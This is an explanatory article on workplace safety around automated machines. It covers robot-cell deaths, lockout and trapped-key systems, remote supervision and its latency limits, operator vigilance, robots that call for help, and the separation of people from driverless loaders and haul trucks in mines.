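The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, reproduces OSHA's summary of a death on March 29, 2018. A 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was fixed. The worker watched two complete cycles without incident, then entered one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

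The fourth condition failed here because the robot was still running its program and never reached a safe state. An earlier lockout could not have helped because the test required power. Stopping the robots and locking them out again before entering would have prevented the death, as would a protective stop triggered by anyone entering the robot's area. The summary does not include a reason for the worker's entry, but two cycles without trouble could easily have made the third seem safe.

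Sometimes a technician has to stand next to a live robot. For this, OSHA recommends manual mode, at the same low speed used for programming by hand, while the technician holds a three-position switch called an enabling device. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops it, and so does clenching the hand, which people tend to do when startled or hurt. The enabling device is one of the few controls that work from inside a cell. Faults that appear only at full speed will not show up in manual mode, so the technician has to watch for those from outside.

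### Reset and restart

During production, the robot's control system has to prevent an unwanted restart, because workers don't lock out the robot each time a light curtain stops it. Machine designers generally separate the reset, which clears the stop and makes the robot ready, from the start command, which sets it moving. Closing a gate or stepping out of a light curtain should neither reset nor start the robot.

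The reset button should be outside the cell, out of reach of anyone inside, and where the person pressing it can see the whole cell. If machinery hides a corner, designers can put a second button there. A worker must press it first, then walk out and press the outer button within a set time. Designers can also use a scanner that blocks the reset while it detects anyone.

On December 2, 2024, an 18-year-old US worker went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a coworker, unaware that anybody was inside, then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the worker. A lock applied by the worker would have kept the robot stopped, and a scanner covering the interior could have blocked the reset.

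OSHA's manual accepts automatic restart for collaborative robots that stop when a person comes close, provided that sensors keep detecting the person and the robot resumes only when nobody is left in the space. Safety then depends on whether the sensors cover every place where a person could be.

A driverless forklift at a water bottling plant in Washington State lacked that coverage. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018) describes the accident, which happened in December 2015. The vehicles stopped and sounded an alarm when their sensors detected an obstacle, and resumed as soon as it was gone. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and triggered the alarm.

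A 45-year-old dock coordinator responded to one of these alarms. Investigators believe he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, and pulled the plastic away. With the obstacle gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered its forks, crushing him against its wheel cover. Another worker saw him slumped over the vehicle and pressed the emergency stop after it began to move again.

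The fifth condition failed because the vehicle stood still only while the plastic blocked its sensors. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have kept the vehicle stopped until somebody reset it by hand. But this depended on workers remembering an extra step every time they dealt with a frequent nuisance, on a vehicle that already looked stopped.

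The investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues add in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* that employers should write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. These measures don't change the vehicle. A better design would require a manual reset whenever something has blocked the vehicle for more than a few seconds. The vehicle could still restart by itself after a pedestrian walks past, which must happen many times a day in a busy warehouse. Lowering the forks at every long stop would also remove the energy that killed him.

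### One key for each person

On September 21, 2026, a robot that stacks goods on pallets crushed a contract worker in his forties at a food plant in Goseong, South Korea. He died four days later. The plant belongs to Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi.

The police and the company give different accounts of how the robot restarted. According to the police account in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the robot had stopped, and the man and a colleague went underneath to inspect it. The colleague came out first, thought the man had come out too, and started the robot. According to the company's account, reported by Lee Chang-eon in the same newspaper, a fault occurred during a test, and workers stopped the equipment and dealt with the problem. The workers were then moved out of the area and the equipment was restarted, without anyone noticing that the man was still inside, tidying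 products on the pallet.

On either account, the fifth condition failed because somebody relied on a belief about who was out of the cell. If the police are right, two people were inspecting a stopped machine, and the obvious remedy is a personal lock for each. The company's version is harder to guard against, because a man tidying a pallet may not count as part of the repair crew, and a plant that gives locks only to its repair staff could leave him without one. A search of the cell before the restart, which the US rule requires, would have found him. A system that gives a key to everyone who enters, whatever their job, would also have covered him.

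In a trapped-key system, turning off the power releases a key from the switch, and nobody can turn the power back on without it. The key opens a lock at the gate, which holds it and releases a smaller key for each person going in. Everyone carries theirs inside. The lock releases the main key only when all the smaller ones are back in place. At Goseong, such a system would have prevented the colleague from restarting the robot while the other man's key was missing.

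The system fails if people share keys. If the colleague had carried the only key, he could have returned it while the other man was still under the robot. People can also follow each other through an open gate without taking a key, and a spare key in a supervisor's drawer defeats the system. The protection comes close to lockout if the main switch cuts the energy supply and the key holds the switch off. If the switch only signals the control system, OSHA's objection to the interlocked gate applies too.

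### A person who stays outside

The US rule on permit-required confined spaces, 29 CFR 1910.146, makes an attendant responsible for knowing who is inside. The attendant must stay outside the space until another attendant takes over. The attendant keeps an accurate count of the people inside, stays in contact with them, orders them out if conditions become dangerous, calls for rescue and keeps unauthorized people away. The attendant may not take on any other duty that would interfere with these.

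A colleague who happens to be nearby is no substitute for someone assigned to keep count of the people inside. In the December 2024 accident and, according to police, at Goseong, the person outside restarted the robot. If keeping count had been their job, both would have had to account for everyone inside before restarting it. The person outside is often also responsible for getting the line running again, which is a good reason to give the count to someone else.

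NIOSH recommended something similar for robots in *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), which followed the death of the die-cast operator whom a robot pinned against a safety pole. He had completed a week's robotics course three weeks earlier, and fellow workers had warned him not to go in while the robot was running. The alert advised that whenever someone has to work within a robot's range, at a minimum another worker who can turn it off should be present. An attendant at a robot cell could do this while keeping the count at the gate, with a stop button in reach and no means of starting the robot.

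Such an attendant is much better at preventing a restart than at interrupting one. Even if the attendant already has a hand on the button, an arm moving at 1 meter per second travels about 45 centimeters before it stops, which is too far to protect somebody reaching into its gripper. Every entry also requires a second person's time. That may be reasonable for an hour's repair in a cramped cell, but few employers are likely to pay for it each time a strip of plastic stops a forklift.

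## Human approval, remote supervision and takeover

An attendant at the gate can watch only one cell. To spread the cost, employers can move the attendant to a control room, as some mines do, where one person oversees several machines through cameras. New European machinery rules require a supervisor function for some driverless machines. A remote supervisor may approve each step before the machine takes it, watch the machine and interrupt it, or take over its controls, and some consoles offer all three. In every case, the person in control is in no danger and knows about the person beside the machine only what the cameras and sensors pick up.

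### Approving each step

Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, tested step approval on a robot arm that tightens the bolt of a clamp joining two pipes, a maintenance task in nuclear research facilities. The arm moves near the bolt, locates it, fits a socket over its head, tightens it, turns back slightly to free the socket, and withdraws. After each step, the arm waits for the operator, who checks a 3D model of its posture, video from a camera beside the tool, and live force and torque readings. The operator then lets the arm continue, makes it repeat the step, or takes manual control.

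The operator is therefore in the loop only between steps. During a step, the operator has to notice a fault in time, like any other supervisor. Either the machine or the operator has full control within a step, so an operator who wants to correct the socket's angle by a few degrees must stop the arm and take over.

An approval is also only as reliable as the operator's check. In one experiment, the researchers gave the arm a bolt position that was wrong by 4.3 centimeters and assumed that the operator had approved it. The operator noticed the error on the video only once the arm was moving, then stopped it and finished the step by hand. Because the researchers staged the missed error, the trial does not show how often people would miss one. But a joint with eight bolts needs 48 approvals, six per bolt, and someone who has seen 47 correct steps will probably check the last one less closely.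 The camera shows the bolt, so the operator would not see a colleague standing behind the arm's elbow.

During an approved step, the best protection came from a control method that lets the arm yield. The researchers pushed a misaligned socket against the bolt 20 times with this method and 20 times with rigid control. Yielding cut the average peak force from 163 to 50 newtons. The rigid arm hit its force limit and stopped in all 20 trials, and the yielding arm in none.

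### Watching and interrupting

A supervisor who only watches has to decide from video, a map and status messages whether something is wrong and whether to wait, while the robot keeps running. Waiting is often sensible because robots recover from many problems without help.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel layouts. Each layout included a planned failure, such as a narrow section where the robot got stuck. Each person could intervene once per layout by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the other participants.

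The robot covered more ground with help from experienced or intermediate users than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices were still about as confident as experienced users, with scores of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10 respectively. In one layout, the robot did better without help, and only a few people noticed the wrong turn it took near the end.

Supervisors' mistakes in this experiment could reduce the ground covered but put no one in danger. Experienced supervisors had learned to be patient with a hesitating robot, which saves time when the robot is stuck against a wall but could be a bad habit when it is moving toward a person.

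### How far a vehicle travels before a supervisor stops it

Suppose a driverless vehicle is moving along a narrow passage at 2 meters per second when somebody steps into its path. The video reaches the supervisor 0.3 seconds late. The supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice the person and 0.5 seconds to act, so the vehicle travels 4.6 meters before it begins to brake. It then brakes at 2 meters per second squared and stops after 1 more second and 1 more meter.

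If the supervisor looks at four vehicles in turn for 5 seconds each, each vehicle goes unwatched for 15 of every 20 seconds. In the worst case, the person steps out just as the supervisor looks away, which adds 15 seconds and 30 meters. The average over all possible moments is about 11 extra meters. The last row of the table assumes that a scanner on the vehicle starts the brakes within 0.1 seconds.

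| What triggers the stop | Delay before braking | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watching this vehicle | 2.3 s | 4.6 m | 5.6 m |
| Supervisor checking four vehicles, worst case | 17.3 s | 34.6 m | 35.6 m |
| Scanner on the vehicle | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 1.2 m |

Better video would not help much. Halving the video delay in the example would save 30 centimeters, and the example leaves out the time the stop command takes to travel back to the vehicle. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports delays between camera and screen of mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds, and *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average of 202 milliseconds over a 5G network. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, driverless car companies reported average one-way delays of about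 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500.

The 2-second allowance for the supervisor is less certain. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of how quickly drivers take back control of automated cars, cites an analysis of 520 cases. Average times in the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Those drivers were already at the wheel, whereas a remote supervisor may first have to find the right screen.

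In a passage with no refuge, a person cannot step aside, so the vehicle will hit someone 5 meters ahead who does not notice it, even if the supervisor is watching. Walking away at 1.6 meters per second helps, because the vehicle then gains only 0.4 meters each second. In the worst case with four vehicles, a person with a 7-meter lead could just stay ahead, but only if they set off at once, did not stumble, and had nearly 30 meters of clear passage.

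Slowing the vehicle shortens its stopping distance but greatly reduces output. To stop within 2 meters, a vehicle with a supervisor's full attention could travel at no more than 0.8 meters per second. If the supervisor checks four vehicles in turn, the limit falls to about 0.12 meters per second, a tenth of walking pace.

A remote supervisor cannot replace an automatic protective stop, which acts on the spot and needs neither attention nor a connection. Remote supervision also depends on an automatic stop in case the link fails. Several self-driving car companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars seek a safe condition, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot reach an operator in time. A vehicle in a tunnel or a warehouse aisle has nowhere to pull over and has to stop where it is. Supervisors are more useful for spotting danger early. They may see a crew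 walking toward the passage or a rack starting to lean, and halt the vehicle minutes before any scanner would react.

### Taking over the controls

During a takeover, the operator controls every movement of the machine. In the bolting study, the operator first stopped the arm, then aligned a handheld stylus with the tool and used it to steer, feeling the contact forces through the stylus. This handover took 3 to 10 seconds. A vehicle moving at 2 meters per second would travel 6 to 20 meters in that time, which is a good reason to stop an industrial machine before anyone takes it over.

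To test manual recovery, Pagliara and colleagues simulated a failed bolt driver and had one experienced operator tighten the bolt remotely 20 times. The operator succeeded 19 times. In the other trial, the arm struck itself and the operator did not notice, although the screen showed the arm's full posture. With one failure in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 25 percent, and other operators might do worse.

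An operator who concentrates on a bolt can easily lose track of the rest of the arm, and in a tight space the elbow may hit a wall or a person. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), researchers had people steer a laboratory arm out of faults and calculated how close its parts came to one another, but only after the trials. Software could run the same calculation while the arm moves, and warn the operator or stop the arm. A different control mode raised success rates by 9.9 percent and saved about 26 seconds per task in the study, though the group was small and made up mostly of novices.

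A supervisor who takes over one machine is also not watching the others, sometimes for several minutes. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of remote bolting at the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in England, where small misalignments and similar problems caused delays of 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes.

Splitting the job between two people reduces this problem. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people supervising twelve robots during training. One did all the steering from a remote console, while the other walked the floor, called for takeovers and put objects back by hand. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) paired a remote operator with one beside the robot and reports that assigning each fault to the better-suited person significantly shortened the work.

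Both studies measured output but did not examine a hazard this arrangement creates. A colleague at a console elsewhere can move the robot while the person on the floor is reaching into its station, so a personal lock or single point of control matters here too.

Remote operators may also lose their manual skill. Someone who steps in only when the automation fails gets little practice, and only on the hardest cases. At the fusion reactor, the median time per bolt ranged from 163 to 240 seconds depending on the operator's experience, so skill clearly matters. There is less evidence that supervisors lose it. The bolting trials all took place on one day, with an operator who had trained beforehand, so they cannot show how skill fades over months of watching. Regular manual runs would be a simple precaution.

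### Attention over a shift

People are poor at watching for rare events, as the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s in research prompted by the lapses of wartime radar operators. In his experiments, detection declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the work since then in *The vigilance decrement*. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites later work in which the decline began after as little as five minutes, depending on the task.

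Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watch. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or more inclined to look away. Klein and Feltmate note that the evidence for the first explanation has been challenged. Growing reluctance would be a particular problem in a control room, where a needless stop halts production and someone may be held responsible for it.

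Laboratory tasks probably understate how hard it is to stay vigilant. In the classic experiments, signals came about 30 times an hour, while a person may step in front of a driverless vehicle a few times a year. But breaks seem to work well. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every 5 minutes markedly reduced the decline in vigilance. Giving a supervisor of live machines such breaks would require a second person to cover them or stopping the machines each time.

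Alarms are the usual remedy for wandering attention, but they can also overload people. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how computer security analysts have to investigate large numbers of alerts, most of them false. When a danger is rare, most alarms tend to be false. If a camera system checks a passage 10,000 times, a person is there once, and the system raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, about 100 of its 101 alarms will be false. A supervisor who has dismissed the first 50 will be inclined to dismiss the next one. Stopping the robot automatically at every alarm would protect the person, but 100 needless stops would be expensive, so designers have to reduce the false alarms first.

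### Machines that ask for help

Engineers reply that nobody needs to watch constantly if the robot can detect when it is in difficulty and call for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) presents an early version of this idea. It trains several copies of the robot's control program on human demonstrations and treats a situation as unfamiliar when the copies produce conflicting actions. It also estimates the chance that the robot will finish its task from its current position. The robot calls a person if the situation is too unfamiliar or the chance of success is too low. It takes back control only when the person's actions match what it would have done and the risk of failure has fallen below a stricter limit.

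Ten people used this and three other methods to supervise three simulated robots, each of which had to thread a ring over a peg. In three of the methods, the robot calls for help, and participants played a memory card game between calls. In the fourth, HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots constantly and decided when to step in. The table gives the averages per session.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
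|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who watched constantly completed little more than half as many tasks as those ThriftyDAgger called, who were also playing cards. SafeDAgger called people most often and had the worst results, a small-scale example of alarm overload. Its calls lasted about 11 actions each, compared with 23 for ThriftyDAgger, so participants spent more of their effort switching between tasks.

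The experiment supports having robots ask for help as a way to save labor, but the method has two weaknesses as a safety measure. ThriftyDAgger sets its limits from the share of moments at which the robot may interrupt the supervisor, so they reflect how much time the supervisor has rather than how much risk is acceptable. The risk it estimates is also only that of failing the task, so the estimate would not prompt a robot to call for help if it were about to complete its task with somebody's hand in the way.

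Newer systems call operators even less often. *Recova* (2026) describes a system in which the robot first tries to recover by itself and calls a person only if it has no suitable skill or the attempt fails, so one operator can cover several stations. But this makes it harder for a nearby worker to tell what a stalled robot will do next, and someone who goes in to clear a jam may find that the robot is about to try again.

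A robot also needs to detect when its own judgment is unreliable. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested six AI models that interpret images and text on simulated failures with known causes. How often the models committed to a diagnosis depended heavily on the layout of the question. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type for which the answer order was varied, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100 percent to 0–6 percent. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier could identify the cause from force readings 99 percent of the time, while no method that used only images got above 55 percent. Remote supervisors who have only video may face the same limit, though nobody has tested this on people.

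Pathak and Krishna also calculate when a robot should ask a person for help. They assign a penalty of 1 unit to a correct repair and 11 to a wrong one, and add 3 for asking a question. They assume the person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, useless 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 59 percent of the time. For a robot that is right 40 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 7.0 units if it acts on its own diagnosis and 5.4 if it asks. The models asked roughly as often when the penalty for a question was low as when it was high. Asking still raised their accuracy to between 70 and 81 percent, roughly the accuracy of the answers they received.

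In a confined workplace, a wrong repair could injure somebody. Raising the penalty for a wrong repair from 10 to 1,000 in the same formula moves the threshold for acting without asking only to 94 percent, because the person's answers are sometimes wrong too. By that formula, a robot that is right 95 percent of the time would do better not to ask, even though it would still be wrong one time in 20. When a mistake could crush someone, neither the robot's guess nor a remote answer is good enough, and the robot should stay stopped until somebody has checked on site.

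Takeover requests can also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that, in road tests of two cars with automated steering, the request came only about half a second before the car left its lane. The supervisor in the example needed four times as long to notice and act.

### Evidence from the field

Most of these experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. Pereira and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that theory about humans in the loop has significantly outpaced field validation. They draw on an earlier study that combined a review of 60 papers with interviews and found that academic ideas of trust, oversight and control differ systematically from what practitioners experience. The survey covers only open, peer-reviewed literature, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

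Driverless cars offer the largest test so far of remote help for autonomous machines. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). It could do this because the assistants mostly answer questions while the car's own system does the driving. Seven driverless-car companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders cannot judge whether one assistant for 43 vehicles is enough.

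## Keeping people and autonomous loaders apart in underground mines

Mines that use driverless loaders underground clear everyone out of the tunnels where the loaders run, and a safety system stops the loaders if anyone comes in. They do not rely on the loader or a remote supervisor to spot a person in time. Driverless taxis, by contrast, can operate with few remote assistants because the cars detect people.

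*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a white paper led by the University of Queensland (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), reports that more than 50 mines have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006. The researchers found no reports of injuries linked to these loaders, which they attribute partly to keeping all other vehicles and pedestrians out of the area where the loaders operate. But they also mention cases in which automated equipment started while people were still inside.

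### The zone and its barriers

ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines, defines an autonomous operating zone as a designated area where machines may run in autonomous mode, handling all their safety-critical functions without an operator. The NSW Resources Regulator, which oversees mine safety in New South Wales, Australia, repeats the definition in its guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020). According to Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punnekkat, in *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, the standard lets people and crewed machines work in the zone if an access control system monitors them. Current practice with underground loaders is stricter and allows nobody in the zone while the loaders are running.

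*Autonomous Vehicles in Mining*, a Holmes Safety Association training presentation, describes an installation with two independent systems. The automation system drives the loader. The area isolation system monitors the entrances and the radio link, and shuts down the automation system if conditions become unsafe. Because the systems are separate, a bug in the driving software should not prevent a shutdown.

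Every entrance has a pair of barriers, one to detect a loader leaving and one to detect a person entering. Some are light curtains that span the tunnel, and others are hinged gates that complete an electrical circuit when closed. Crossing a light curtain or opening a gate stops the loader immediately. The control panel beside each barrier also has an emergency stop button.

A moving loader needs far more room to stop than a fixed arm. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues worked on a tunnel 6 meters wide, for machines up to 3 meters wide and traveling at up to 30 kilometers per hour. If such a machine takes 1 second to react to a broken beam and then brakes at 2 meters per second squared, it travels about 26 meters before it stops. In that time, a person who walks in covers 8 meters. If a machine could be heading for the entrance at full speed, the beam must be at least 34 meters from the end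 of the machine's route, compared with less than 1 meter for the light curtain in front of the welding arm.

Miners may also have to pass through a zone to escape a fire or rockfall. The Holmes Safety Association expects them to break the barrier in an emergency, because that stops the loader and makes the tunnel safe to walk through. It advises miners to look at idle barriers and learn how to breach them. Few other stop controls let ordinary workers halt production with explicit permission.

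Someone deep inside the zone cannot reach a barrier, so the design by Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues includes stop buttons on the tunnel walls. Even with a button every 100 meters, a person could be half a minute's walk from the nearest one. A machine at full speed covers about 260 meters in that time, so the buttons cannot replace keeping people out of the zone.

### Broken beams, power dips and lost radio contact

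In the Holmes Safety Association installation, the isolation system shuts the loaders down if somebody breaches a barrier, if the power dips or fails at a barrier or within the isolation system, if the radio link to the loader drops out or lags, or if the operator presses the emergency stop. A lagging link triggers a shutdown because a stop command sent over it could arrive too late.

Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues describe how a safety controller can cover most of these with one mechanism. The controller continuously sends the machines a signal, called a heartbeat, and stops them by ending the signal, on the same principle as the light curtain at the welding arm. The machines send heartbeats too, and if one machine's heartbeat stops, all the machines in the zone stop. People then have to restart them by hand.

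Published figures for the production lost in a single shutdown are scarce, but a made-up example gives a rough idea. Suppose three loaders share a zone and each delivers 14 tonnes of rock every 6 minutes, or 7 tonnes a minute in total. A searcher needs 10 minutes to reach the zone and another 8 to walk its 800 meters of tunnel. An operator can clear a radio dropout from the control room in 2 minutes.

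| Cause of the stop | Could somebody have come in? | Needed before restart | Rock not moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken beam or open gate | Yes, somebody probably did | Search on foot | About 130 tonnes |
| Power dip at a barrier | Yes, while the barrier was dead | Search on foot | About 130 tonnes |
| Radio link lost or lagging | No, if the barriers kept working | Check of the link | 14 tonnes |
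| Operator's emergency stop | Depends on the reason for it | Depends on the reason for it | 14 to 130 tonnes |

A dozen short network dropouts in a shift would reduce production more than one search. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify lost network connections as a common cause of lost productivity. *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, a World Mining Congress paper by Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas, reports frequent Wi-Fi dropouts at one mine that kept operators from working consistently on the days they occurred.

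Frequent dropouts are also a safety problem. An operator who routinely clears them remotely may easily do the same after a power dip, when somebody could have walked past a barrier that had lost power. The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) lists the risk of somebody restarting a machine remotely without knowing what is around it. A sensible isolation system would block remote resets after any barrier fault.

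Mines accept these drawbacks because autonomous loaders can keep working through blasting and shift changes, when people have to leave. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, buckets filled by remote control hold less on average than those filled by a driver on board, but the extra working hours more than make up for it. The zone also delays other crews. When the Northparkes mine in Australia prepared for autonomous loaders, planners realized that closing the loading areas would block access to and through parts of the mine and disrupt many other jobs.

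### Entering the zone and handing it back

Even in a zone with no drivers, people have to go in to inspect the tunnels, maintain the roadway and repair the machines, as the NSW Resources Regulator points out. The details vary from mine to mine, but a safe entry and return should involve these steps:

1. The worker asks the control room operator, who is in charge of the zone while it is active.
2. The operator stops every loader in the zone, and the isolation system prevents them from driving.
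3. Somebody trained on the system opens the barrier. Anyone who will work on a loader also locks out that machine.
4. When the work is done, somebody searches the zone on foot.
5. The last person out closes the barriers and resets them from outside.
6. The control room restarts the loaders only after receiving an all-clear.

The equipment maker Epiroc describes part of this sequence at the Hemlo mine in Canada, where a driver was bringing a loader to the zone. He stopped before the first light curtain, because crossing it would have shut down the whole level and set off an alarm at the surface. He got out and walked the area to make sure nobody was there. Then he took an electronic key from a box near the curtain and plugged it into a socket under his seat, which identified the loader to the safety system as permitted to enter. A red status light changed to flashing yellow, and he could drive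 on to the second curtain.

The Hemlo key identifies a machine, while the keys in a trapped-key system account for people. When the loader's key is in its socket, the system registers the loader but not a mechanic who came in on foot. Epiroc mentions a plan to put tracking tags on miners' hard hats by the end of 2018, which would help the system detect people on foot. But a miner whose tag had a flat battery would disappear from the map, so a missing signal should count as a person in the zone until somebody finds them.

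Burgess-Limerick and colleagues mention incidents in which equipment started up while people were at another working face, a place where loaders dig, inside the same isolated zone. Barriers register only people who cross them, so an intact perimeter doesn't show that the zone is empty. The search therefore has to cover the whole zone, not just the tunnel where a crew has been working. In the example, the search took 8 minutes because the tunnel was a single 800-meter stretch, and it would take longer with side tunnels. Splitting the zone into smaller ones, each with its own barriers, would shorten the search and leave more loaders running, but it would cost more to build.

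Handing a loader back to a human driver also takes coordination. At the mine in the World Mining Congress study, whoever collects a loader has to put up barriers, secure the passes, replace covers, reattach chains and know what the control room operator was doing there. The Western Australian code recommends that a member of the autonomous mining team brief rescue teams and, if necessary, escort them into the zone.

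### What the control room sees

How much an operator can see depends on the loader's mode. The Holmes Safety Association distinguishes three modes. In teleremote, the operator controls everything the machine does, and in copilot, the loader steers itself but the operator can still correct it. The operator's view is limited in both. In autopilot, the loader follows a stored map with the help of a laser scanner, and the operator may be running several loaders without looking at this one's screen. The association's presentation warns miners, "I Can't See You In Autopilot!"

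Operators also lose the sound and feel of the machine. At Northparkes the loaders carry microphones, but operators leave the sound off because the noise is a nuisance. One operator learned to judge whether the bucket was on the ground by watching for the camera picture to shake. Staff in a distant room cannot feel a rough road, so they may let loaders drive fast enough to damage the machines.

Better displays solved some of these problems. Northparkes operators kept a list of faults and wishes, and the designers responded to many of them. Loaders had been hitting the tunnel walls under remote control, so the designers used the laser scanners to show how close the walls were and to brake if necessary. They also cut the number of fault alarms. Before that, an operator used to trivial messages had at least once failed to react to a critical one. The crews found that one person could run four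 loaders, but three was best because four was too tiring.

Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues studied how staff at an underground mine share information, using ten interviews and three days of observation. Five of the people they interviewed worked in the control room. The alarms there were only visual, so no sound alerted operators to look at a different screen. Operators commonly recognized alerts about faulty cameras and sensors, but not all of them mentioned conditions in the tunnel. Shift handovers were short and varied between operators.

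The control room staff rarely spoke to the people underground unless a task required it. They felt isolated, partly because the underground crew worked a different shift, and some had lost interest in the weekly meeting. The main link was a supervisor who began each shift in the control room and then spent most of it underground. This is a small sample from one mine, but the two groups have to agree on whether a zone is empty, and a hurried handover can fail to mention a crew that is still inside when the shift changes.

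Luleå University of Technology (2026) reports similar conclusions from a thesis by Erik Lund, which includes a case study of an autonomous transport system in a Swedish mine. Lund found that automation changes operators' work instead of replacing them. Their work shifts to monitoring and coordination, which places new demands on their attention, judgment and collaboration.

Some mines keep the control room underground, which staff there thought helped communication, while others put it on the surface or in a distant city. Staffing may matter more than location. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a study of several mine control rooms in which controllers often went up to six hours without a break, and sometimes a whole shift, because nobody could relieve them. People's vigilance declines quickly, so a controller in the sixth hour without a break is a weak safeguard.

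A 2019 collision in New South Wales shows the risk of relying on the supervisor as the main safeguard. A trainee operator under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers at a surface mine. A procedure required crewed machines to stay out of the bulldozers' lanes, but no barrier enforced it. An excavator entered a lane while the trainee was looking for a fault on another bulldozer. Camera images of the scene were on the trainee's display throughout, but in a small side panel. The bulldozer in that lane reversed into the excavator and kept pushing toward its programmed position for about 14 seconds, hitting the excavator repeatedly. The excavator's driver was unhurt.

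### Two trucks that were only paused

The best-documented case of people misreading a stopped mining machine is a near miss in December 2019. It comes from surface mining, where driverless haul trucks carry rock along the roads of open-pit mines and people have far more room to escape than in a tunnel. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), published by Western Australia's mining regulator at the time, the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), describes the incident.

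Two driverless trucks stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact and could not resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away. They also gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area.

The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, though the trucks themselves had stayed connected throughout. The control system keeps a virtual safety bubble around any vehicle that loses contact, and the bubble was holding the trucks in exception mode. When the last of those vehicles was switched off, its bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous command. Each sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab of the first truck, braked and switched to manual. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

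DMIRS names three direct causes. The operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not recognize that the trucks were in exception mode, and deactivating the light vehicles allowed the trucks to resume. It adds seven contributory causes:

- The trucks were in exception mode and not suspended, so they were unsafe to approach.
- People did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode.
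- The communications network had little redundancy.
- Staff could override functions that designers had intended as critical safety controls.
- The operators did not look at the lights on the trucks that indicate their mode.
- Earlier communication problems may have dulled the operators' sense of danger.
- The trucks did not detect a person about to board.

The fourth cause is the most troubling. Only the bubble was keeping the trucks still, and the people who removed it thought they were cleaning up after a network failure. The system did not link deactivating a vehicle to the two people on foot beside the trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues stress that every component worked as designed, so a search for broken parts alone would have missed the danger.

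The operators mistook a paused machine for a disabled one, much like the worker who pulled the plastic off the driverless forklift. Suspending or isolating the trucks first would have kept them still. The horn gave both operators just enough warning. A 3-meter-wide machine in the middle of the 6-meter-wide tunnel would have left the second operator 1.5 meters on each side.

In an underground mine, a tripped barrier stops every loader in the zone, but a colleague at the entrance can reset it. Anyone approaching a loader therefore also needs to isolate that machine.

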